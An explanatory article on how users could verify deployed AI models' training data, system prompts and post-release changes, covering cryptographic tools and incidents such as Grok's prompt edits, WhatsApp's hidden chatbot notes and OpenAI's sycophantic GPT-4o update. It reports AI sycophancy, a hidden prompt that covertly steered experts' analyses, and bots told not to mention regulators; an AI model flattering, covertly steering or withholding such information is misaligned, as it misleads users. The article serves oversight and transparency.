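# Verifying the training data, system prompts and runtime modifications of deployed AI models

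## What shapes a deployed model's answers, and what would a user need to check?

An AI chatbot's answers depend on the data used to train the model, the instructions it receives before the user's message, and any changes made to it since release. Users can't see these in the answers, and the model usually runs on a company's computers rather than their own. Verifying a deployed model means checking these three things from outside the company.

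A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights. Before anyone can chat with the model, its deployer adds many other components around it, most of which affect its output.

### The parties

The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and the provider runs it and returns the answers. Often one company does both, but customers can also get Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* is Amazon's documentation page for one of those models.

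A deploying business builds a product on a model that it rents from a provider, and the user is whoever talks to that product. OpenAI calls the deploying business a "developer", even though OpenAI developed the model. The verifier is whoever checks a claim about the model: the user, an auditor, a regulator, or a program acting for one of them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of security in rented AI models, also includes outside sources, whose web pages and files enter the model's input, and intermediaries such as resellers, which pass requests on to a provider.

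### One request, from the screen to the answer

Suppose a shoe shop runs its support chat on a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private. A customer asks whether they can return worn shoes.

The shop's software adds other text to that question before sending it to the model. It puts a system prompt first, which might instruct the model to be polite and to discuss only the shop's products, and it includes the earlier messages of the chat. It may also search the shop's own pages and paste in the returns policy, or attach descriptions of tools, which are programs the model can call, such as an order lookup. The pasted policy and the tool descriptions are injected context, which is text in the input, other than the system prompt, that the user did not write. Zhou and colleagues point out that the model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words),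 and that nothing in current models enforces a separation between instructions and other content.

The provider then adds its own text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, assigns a role to every message in the input. "System" marks OpenAI's messages, "developer" those of the deploying business (here, the shop), "user" the customer's, "assistant" the model's replies and "tool" the output of programs. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's outrank the shop's, and the shop's outrank the customer's. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of the system and developer messages. The shop may be unaware of the system messages too. Some models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI shows customers at most a summary of it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI's software cuts part of it,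 possibly without the user noticing.

Many of these additions are mundane. When a request to Anthropic includes tools, the company automatically adds a system prompt that enables tool use. This prompt takes up 286 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. Some tools run on the shop's servers, and others, such as web search, run on Anthropic's.

Next, a router sends the request to a model, and the name in the request may not identify which one. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to a recent ChatGPT model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records it switching models on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Under Anthropic's stricter policy, described in *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID never change, and an updated version gets a new ID. The router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, and Anthropic says this occasionally produces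 minor differences in behaviour.

The business can also let a different model answer some requests. Safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous material, sometimes decline a request to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* explains that if the business has switched on a fallback, another model, such as Claude Opus 5, then handles the request. The shoe shop's customer would get an answer without being told that the model had changed.

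The weights that compute a model's answers come from two stages of training. Pretraining uses an enormous collection of text, while fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples and ratings to shape how the model converses, follows instructions and refuses. The descriptions of this data that customers see can be very brief. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* lists "publicly available information through July 2025" and points to a fuller page. New weights come out every few months. Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, followed by 5.1 and then, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, by 5.2 on 9 November.

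The provider decides how precisely to store the model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller version can run on cheaper hardware. Rounding the weights this way is called quantization, and it can change the model's answers.

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. The temperature setting controls how often the rule picks less likely tokens; at zero, it always picks the most likely one. Customers can't always choose the temperature. OpenAI accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, and AWS requires 1.0 for Claude Fable 5. A separate setting, effort, controls how deeply the model reasons before answering. Its default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Claude Fable 5.2, so switching between them changes the effort level unless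 the customer sets it explicitly.

Filters may then block or stop the answer. During some long-running tasks on GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI runs a monitor that can halt a conversation for review. The shop may also have its own filters.

| Part | Who controls it | How often it changes | What a user would have to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Developer | With each newly pretrained model | The sources, the filtering steps, and evidence that this data produced these weights |
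| Fine-tuning data | Developer; sometimes the deploying business | With each new version | The examples and ratings, with the same evidence |
| Weights | Developer sets them, provider loads them | Every few months; at any time behind a moving name | A fingerprint of the file in use, to compare with the released one |
| System prompt | Provider and deploying business | At any time, even between two chats | The full text for this request |
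| Injected context | Provider, deploying business, outside websites | With every request | Everything else that entered the input |
| Tools | Whoever runs them | Whenever their owner edits them | The descriptions, the calls and the results |
| Routing | Provider or intermediary | Possibly with every request | Which model took this request |
| Numerical precision | Provider | Whenever it reconfigures its servers | The number format in use |
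| Sampling and effort | Provider, partly the deploying business | Possibly with every request | The settings and the source of randomness |
| Output filters | Provider and deploying business | At any time | The rules, and whether they touched this answer |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving what a provider ran, formally defines a configuration that covers most of the table: the weights, their number format, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the templates, the hidden injections, the sampling rule, the stopping rule and some technical items. All of these except the weights are small. Training data is not on the list because it shapes the model before the model answers anything. Checking it is a separate problem, and a provider could pass every test of its running system without proving what the model was trained on.

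For the running system, Zhou and colleagues give an exact condition. Let $M^*$ be the model that the customer contracted for and $S$ whatever actually serves the requests. For every input $x$ in the customer's workload,

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon$$

Here $S(x)$ and $M^*(x)$ are probability distributions over complete outputs, including hidden reasoning. $D$ is an agreed measure of the distance between them, and $\epsilon$ allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. The condition must compare distributions because an honest provider's model can give different answers to the same question, so one odd reply doesn't show that the condition has been broken. A second condition is that the bill must match the published price of the tokens the service actually consumed.

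### Who can see what

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for download, so a verifier can keep and run a trusted copy, called the reference weights. This copy shows what the named model is, but not what a particular provider runs under that name, at what precision, or behind which system prompt. A developer can also publish the weights without publishing the training data.

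With a closed model, the developer has the data and the weights. The provider sees prompts, outputs and the whole serving setup, but may know little about the training if it is a different company. The shop sees its own system prompt and tools, the model's name and the token count on the bill. The customer sees the chat. An outside verifier starts with about as much access as the customer, unless someone grants more.

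Someone who runs an open-weight model at home is in the best position to check what shapes its answers, because they are also the provider and control everything in the table except how the model was trained.

### Disclosure, binding and proof

Disclosure means telling people something. Binding means fixing it so that it cannot change unnoticed. Proof means giving a verifier a way to check that a claim is true. A company can do any one of these without the others.

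If the shop posts its assistant's system prompt on its website, it has disclosed the prompt, but customers have only the shop's word that the assistant runs on it. The shop could also edit the page at any time. Disclosure may be partial, too. For example, Anthropic's *System prompts* has one version of the core prompt for current models in the Claude apps, but some chats use versions that the company does not publish.

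Suppose the shop keeps its prompt secret but publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the text. The shop can't later pass off a different prompt as the original, even though nobody outside has read the original. It might never reveal the prompt, or might reveal it only to a regulator. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes this arrangement for facts about a model such as its training data.

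The commitment alone can't establish that the assistant used the committed prompt to answer this customer's question. That requires a proof about the answer, which can also keep the prompt hidden. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the same sequence for an insurance company with a private model. The company commits to one model for the audit and afterwards proves to customers that their results came from that model.

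The same distinctions apply to training data. Model cards, the summaries that developers publish alongside models, only describe a dataset. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes binding a dataset to a signed, versioned record, with fingerprints that expose later tampering. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cautions that even a permanent public record of a dataset's origins does not prove what the training set contained.

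Checking one part of a system also leaves the other parts unchecked. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on secret tampering with AI, treats the weights as intact if nobody has modified them secretly or without authority, in training or in use. An attacker could replace the system prompt without changing the weights. If the model has a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, the new prompt could contain the trigger.

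### The cryptographic tools

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A toy version that can be worked out by hand numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the text (ignoring spaces), adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The prompt "be kind" gives 2×1 + 5×2 + 11×3 + 9×4 + 14×5 + 4×6 = 175, which leaves 78. Changing one letter to get "be king" makes the sum 193, which leaves 96. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs instead of 97. If a developer publishes the hash of an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the file can check that the copy is unmodified.

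A bare hash doesn't hide a short prompt well, because an outsider can hash guesses until one matches. A **commitment** therefore adds a random value, and *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the usual method, which is to hash the message and the random value together. If the shop's random letters are "qz", it hashes "be kind qz", gets a sum of 502, and publishes the remainder, 17. To open the commitment, the shop reveals the prompt and the letters so that anyone can redo the sum. A good commitment is hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything about the message from the published value, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open it to a different message. The toy hash isn't binding, because "be rude dj" adds up to 308 and also leaves 17. Finding such a pair by trial and error is infeasible with SHA-256.

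A **digital signature** ties a file to whoever holds a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and forging one for a new file without the secret key is computationally infeasible. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. Song objects to signed receipts from providers because a provider that cheats its customers could also sign a false receipt.

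A **Merkle tree** commits its owner to a long list. The owner hashes every entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. The owner can then show that a document belongs to a list of about a million using only that document and 20 hashes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses Merkle trees to commit a provider to its model and to a record of the computation.

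A **transparency log** is a public list that people can add entries to, but nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends logging the hashes of training datasets before training begins, so that a developer can't rewrite the record afterwards.

A **trusted execution environment** is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program, even from the machine's operator. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. Anyone who relies on that statement is trusting the hardware and its maker.

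In a **zero-knowledge proof**, as Balan and colleagues describe it, an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement, no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns nothing beyond the statement's truth. In the shoe shop's case, the statement could be that a model and a system prompt, each matching a published commitment, produced the reply about worn shoes. The customer could check this without seeing the weights or the prompt.

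## Do published system prompts show what a chatbot was told?

A published system prompt shows the text a company chose to release, but readers have to trust that the chatbot received the same text. Most companies don't publish their system prompts at all. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose prompts had problems several times in 2025 while outsiders were reading them.

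### Grok in 2025

In February 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 3, users on X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI had left Grok's prompts open for users to review (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the line, blamed an employee for adding it without asking anyone, and said the company had reverted it at once. He also argued that the system was working as it should. That seems fair, since users caught the instruction by reading the prompt, but they needed his confirmation to know the text was real.

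The next incident began in the early hours of 14 May 2025, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about HBO's name changes or a baseball player's salary. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised more checks on employees and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and their revision history, so that the public could comment on every change.

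*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces one week of edits to the repository in July. On 9 July xAI deleted a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them, and a similar line returned on 12 July. On 15 July the company removed a passage about dry humour and vulgarity, and added an instruction for Grok to form its own view instead of relying on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, writes that xAI added this instruction because Grok 4, when users asked what it thought, had been searching for what Musk or xAI had said on the topic.

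In the same month, xAI published an explanation of why Grok had been posting antisemitic tropes, quoting the prompt text it blamed, including the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. So by xAI's own account, Grok had been running on an instruction missing from the public record, two months after the company promised to publish its prompts.

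### Why the repository can't settle it

xAI's staff updated the repository by hand. Someone had to change the live prompt and then remember to copy the change to GitHub, and nothing technical forced the two to match. Willison's advice was to have the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

GitHub's revision history dates each published version, and quietly rewriting that history is risky because other people hold copies. But it records only changes to the published file, not to the text on xAI's servers.

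Even a perfectly up-to-date repository may not show the full prompt, because a published file can be a template, a text with blanks that a program fills in when a request arrives. xAI changed one such file in July 2025, `grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2`, whose `.j2` ending marks it as a template. Suppose the shoe shop from the previous section published a prompt reading "Today is [DATE]. Apply these return rules: [RULES]." Its customers would learn that rules exist but not what they are. Templates can also contain conditions, such as a paragraph that goes only to customers in one country, so two people could get different instructions from the same published file. To know what the model received in a particular chat, a reader would need the filled-in text for that request, together with an attestation from the machine or a proof tied to the answer.

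It's also unclear how well xAI still maintains the repository. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices, dates the repository's last update to December 2025, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The prompts may not have changed in those months, though that would be surprising after at least three rounds of edits in one week of July 2025. An outsider can't tell whether the prompts stayed the same or xAI stopped updating the repository.

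### Who publishes what

Of the nine companies in the index, two publish the system prompts of their deployed models.

| Company | What it publishes | What is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, with a log of changes | Descriptions of various tools; prompts for use through the API |
| xAI | Prompts for Grok 3 and Grok 4, the Grok bot and the Explain feature on X, and text it adds to API requests | Whatever fills the templates; at least one instruction in use in July 2025 |
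| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | Nothing | Everything |

Other businesses' software sends requests to a model through the API. Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to those requests, so even if the shoe shop's assistant ran on Claude, customers would learn nothing about it from Anthropic's page.

The missing tool descriptions matter because they can include instructions on when and how to use each tool. A reader of the published prompt could therefore know Claude's instructions on tone in detail and still not know when it is told to search the web. Willison reported the omission in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found that the 2026 prompts still left the descriptions out.

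Within these limits, Anthropic's log is useful because readers can compare versions of a prompt. By the time of the index, it had three updates each for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Neumann and colleagues compared versions and found that, within a few months, the prompt went from permitting creative writing with sexual or violent themes, under some conditions, to ruling out graphic content of that kind. A user without the log might have noticed that Claude had become stricter, but could not have told whether a new prompt or new weights were responsible.

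In the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from late 2025, Anthropic and xAI were also the only companies that published their system prompts. More companies have agreed to show their prompts to a regulator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the bloc's AI law, asks signatories to provide the system prompt in a report on each model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, while Meta has declined. xAI has signed its safety and security chapter, which contains this measure.

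### Instructions outside the system prompt

In October 2026 it emerged that WhatsApp had been placing instructions for a chatbot inside its public help pages. Such instructions are injected context, so a company could publish its whole system prompt without including them.

*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes how Saltman's company, Redact, found the notes. Redact sells software that deletes people's old posts and messages, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It came across the first notes on 8 October, then read all 545 pages that WhatsApp's help centre links to and found 102 blocks of text that never appeared on screen, spread across 80 of the pages. *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German AI news site, gives the blocks' label as "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", in which LLM presumably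 stands for large language model.

Most of the notes were routine, but two stood out. The routine ones clarified words that people confuse or directed a question to the right page, and at least one protected users by telling the bot never to suggest entering a false age.

One note was on the page about deleting an account. WhatsApp allows deletion only from inside the app on the user's main phone, so anyone who has lost the phone or the number can't delete their account. The note instructed the bot to tell these users that WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 in the US, and deactivated ones after 30. It continued: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The bot was also not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or that the user could try another phone.

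The other was on the page about reporting and blocking, and applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. From then on, the bot was to avoid citing privacy laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even if the user brought them up, and to refer legal matters to a qualified professional.

WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED that the notes were meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages through a bug, since fixed. It wanted its bots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". That is a reasonable defence of the second note but a weaker one of the first, because telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) also points out that WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users they may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

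The evidence that the notes existed is very good, partly because it doesn't depend on either side's account. The Internet Archive, which saves dated copies of web pages, has a copy of the deletion page from 9 October with the note in it and one from 18 October without it. WIRED's journalists checked the archived code themselves, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Redact read the instructions but not the bot's answers, so it is unknown whether the bot ever obeyed. The fix also doesn't show that WhatsApp dropped the instructions. If the bug was that they were visible in the page code, the bot may still be receiving them another way.

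### Would users notice?

Published system prompts probably don't show what a chatbot was told, judging by a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people who work in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent roughly an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

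Along the way each participant had to make four analytical choices that had two defensible options apiece. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to adjust for differences in levels or to compare changes over time between groups (a method called difference-in-differences)
- whether to assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms
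- whether to weight the results by production or count each farm equally

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation, and the participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers set this preference through a hidden system prompt, which also told the agent to stay honest, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

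On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper also reports this as a 72-percentage-point effect. If people follow the agent equally often whichever option it favours, 86% choose option A when the agent favours A and 14% choose it when the agent favours B, a difference of 72 points.

Participants who had already taken a side when the agent disagreed with them switched 60% of the time. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's position in advance.

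The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The indirect effect may have been larger. In an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

I would not read the 86% as the share of people whom any hidden prompt can steer.

 

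The participants were new to farming data, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers tested a single task with synthetic data and registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the stakes were low and the choices were fairly value-neutral. Lasser suspects that people are harder to sway on matters they care about.

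The researchers also ran the agent with no assigned lean, and it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. A published prompt would reveal a lean that someone wrote into it, but not this one, which came from the model.

### The case for secrecy

Neumann and colleagues list reasons companies keep prompts private. A prompt may contain proprietary methods. Secrecy may also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as instructions, and it may keep users from identifying and working around safety rules.

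The security argument for keeping prompts secret has some force, since a list of what a bot must refuse helps people trying to get past it. The argument weakens once the prompt has leaked, and prompts leak often. In July 2025, one GitHub collection of prompts from AI tools had about 65,900 stars, which are similar to bookmarks. Secrecy mostly keeps prompts from ordinary users, since a determined attacker can look up the leaked copies. Those copies are still a poor substitute for publication, because they go out of date and nobody vouches for them.

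The commercial argument is harder to dismiss. A small company's product may be little more than a rented model and a carefully written prompt, which a competitor could copy in seconds. That is a reason to keep the prompt from competitors, but the company could still show it to a regulator or publish a commitment to it. The argument also barely applies to an instruction not to mention regulators, which has no obvious value as a trade secret.

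On the other side, the Future of Life Institute argues that without the prompt, outside experts can't easily verify a company's safety claims or replicate its results. Babuschkin once made a similar argument for xAI in a post that has since disappeared, writing that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks of Grok.

Before asking users what they wanted, Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts, 32 from official sources and the rest from popular GitHub collections. They labelled 41 prompts by hand, then used software to sort the full set into seven topics: the AI's role, its capabilities, its communication style, safety and compliance, technical operation, values, and the quality of its responses. The collection consists mostly of hobby projects, since 1,107 of the prompts belong to single-purpose custom chatbots.

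They then surveyed 109 people. Participants saw real examples from Anthropic and xAI, divided 100 points among possible benefits and another 100 among possible risks, and chose their most important values from a list of thirteen. Privacy and freedom from bias were priorities. Participants overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts and some control over them, though the kind of control they found meaningful depended on what the prompt governed. Because participants had just learned about hidden instructions, they were probably more interested in seeing them than users who have never heard of them. Still, this is evidence that users object to the current arrangement once they understand it.

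### Disclosure to government buyers

Neumann and colleagues note that some governments now ask vendors for their system prompts for compliance. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors had to be open about any ideological judgments built into a model, and could do this by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation.

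The White House budget office issued a memo in December 2025 on how agencies should apply the order. Agencies were to ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. A vendor could supply all of these without disclosing its prompt. Anything a vendor does disclose goes to the agency, and the public may never see it. An agency that receives a prompt is in much the same position as a reader of xAI's repository, except that the agency has a contract it can enforce.

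### Checking without the company's help

When asked, a chatbot can often reproduce its system prompt accurately, because the prompt is part of the model's input. But it can also paraphrase, leave parts out, invent something plausible, or follow an instruction to keep the prompt confidential, and users may not be able to tell these responses apart.

During the May 2025 incident, CNBC reproduced Grok's "white genocide" answers and asked the chatbot whether it was specifically programmed to promote the idea. Grok replied that it was not. xAI then announced that an edit to the prompt had directed Grok's answers on a political topic.

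A second example shows how hard it is to interpret a refusal. In July 2025 an anonymous user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt, and it replied that it was unable to show it. The user asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Grok answered yes. Willison reported this as a change of policy by xAI, then added two corrections. First, a screenshot from another user suggested that the text had been cut off because the website failed to display formatting tags in the prompt properly. Willison then realized that the text in the screenshot might not be Heavy's prompt, since the model could have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. He concluded that it was impossible to tell. Grok's "yes" didn't help, because a model can easily agree with a leading question.

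A statistical test gives firmer evidence if the tester already has a candidate prompt. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for prompt owners who suspect that someone has copied their prompt. The tester runs the same model as the suspect service with the candidate prompt, asks both the same questions, and collects many answers from each. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the tester measures how far apart the two groups are on average.

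Some distance will arise by chance, because models vary their answers. To find out how much, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups at random and measures again, many times over. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real distance, $p$ is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.004. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large distance, so the two systems differ in some way. The paper found that even small changes to a prompt can shift the answers enough for the test to detect.

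Testers could use the same method to check a published prompt. If the service's answers clearly differ from those of the tester's copy of the model running the published prompt, the cause might be another prompt, but it could also be a different model version, a different temperature or injected text. Finding no difference shows only that the two systems behaved alike on the questions asked.

That is a serious limit for instructions like WhatsApp's, which apply only in particular situations. Suppose a hidden rule affects one conversation in 500 and a tester sends 200 typical questions. The chance that at least one of them triggers the rule is $1-(499/500)^{200}$, or about 33%, and the tester would probably overlook a single odd answer anyway. A tester could ask about lawyers and regulators directly, but would first need a reason to suspect the rule.

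## What do providers change after release, and do users find out?

Users often notice when a provider changes a model, but they usually can't work out what changed until the company explains it, which can take weeks. Other changes became known only because someone read a log file or a 319-page safety document.

### Eight kinds of change

| Change | How it works | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
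| New weights under an old name | The provider trains the model further and keeps the name | A different tone or different judgements |
| Quantization | The provider rounds the weights to fewer bits | Often nothing; perhaps more mistakes on hard tasks |
| Routing | A program picks a model for each request | A jump in speed or style between two messages |
| Smaller reasoning budget | The model reasons less before it answers | Faster, shallower answers |
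| Injected reminders and prompt edits | The provider adds text to the model's input | New habits, such as shorter answers or more warnings |
| Output filters | A classifier blocks or stops an answer | A refusal, or an answer that breaks off |
| Steering | The provider shifts the model's internal numbers while it runs | Perhaps only a worse or oddly slanted answer |
| Inserted advertising | The provider has the model mention a product | A recommendation that looks like any other |

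Steering works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to each token. The provider finds a list of numbers $v$ that corresponds to some trait and adds a multiple of it to the activations $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The value of $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the trait. The weights and the prompt stay the same, so a user who verified both would still miss the change.

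Providers can make any of these changes to save money or improve safety. Any of them, except perhaps advertising, can also result from a fault. Users mostly see the effect and have to guess the reason.

### New weights: GPT-4o in April 2025

By May 2025, a year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without renaming it. An update it rolled out on 24 and 25 April made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

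The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The company now thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

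By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new one, the new one with a corrective prompt, and the old one again. The prompt edit also shows why providers want to be able to make changes without notice, since waiting to announce it would have prolonged the harmful behaviour.

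OpenAI should still have announced the original update. It admitted that it hadn't done so because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information.

### Faults: Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints are often unfounded. This time the users were right, although the weights hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults in its serving systems.

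The first fault began on 5 August and initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platforms on 16 September.

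The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. For example, the answer to a question in English might include a Thai word. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault involved numerical precision. Anthropic's software computed token probabilities at 16 bits but ran some later steps at 32 bits, and the results could differ on which token was most likely. The software then sometimes excluded the best token. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5, suspected it on Opus 3,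 and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the final answer right. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes, and it published a full explanation on 17 September. Anthropic had the weights, code and logs, whereas a customer who saw only the answers had little chance of diagnosing the faults.

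Anthropic also states in the postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This addresses a common suspicion that companies switch to cheaper versions at busy times, but outsiders cannot verify the claim.

### Savings: Claude Code in spring 2026

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) attributes the next round of complaints to a different cause, three product changes that affected different users at different times. By mid-April the complaints were drawing press coverage, and Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who had written that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Anthropic published its explanation about a week later in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

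- **Less reasoning.** On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen and used up customers' allowances. Its own tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- **Lost reasoning.** From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, which would make resuming cheaper. A bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things and repeated itself. Anthropic thinks the bug also drained customers' usage limits faster, which is the opposite of what the change was for. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
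- **A length limit.** On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt capping most final answers at 100 words and the text between tool calls at 25. Weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later included one on which scores fell by 3%, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic says in the same post that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the weights, but when it lowered the default, it deliberately traded some quality for speed and lower cost. This was also the best disclosed of the three changes, since a message in Claude Code explained it and users could switch back, though most stayed on medium. People who miss or dismiss a notice may still experience the change as an unexplained decline.

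### Routing for safety, and for other reasons

A single product name can refer to several models. GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT in August 2025 as a main model, a faster "mini" model and several reasoning models, with a router choosing among them (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented this as a simpler alternative to a confusing menu of models.

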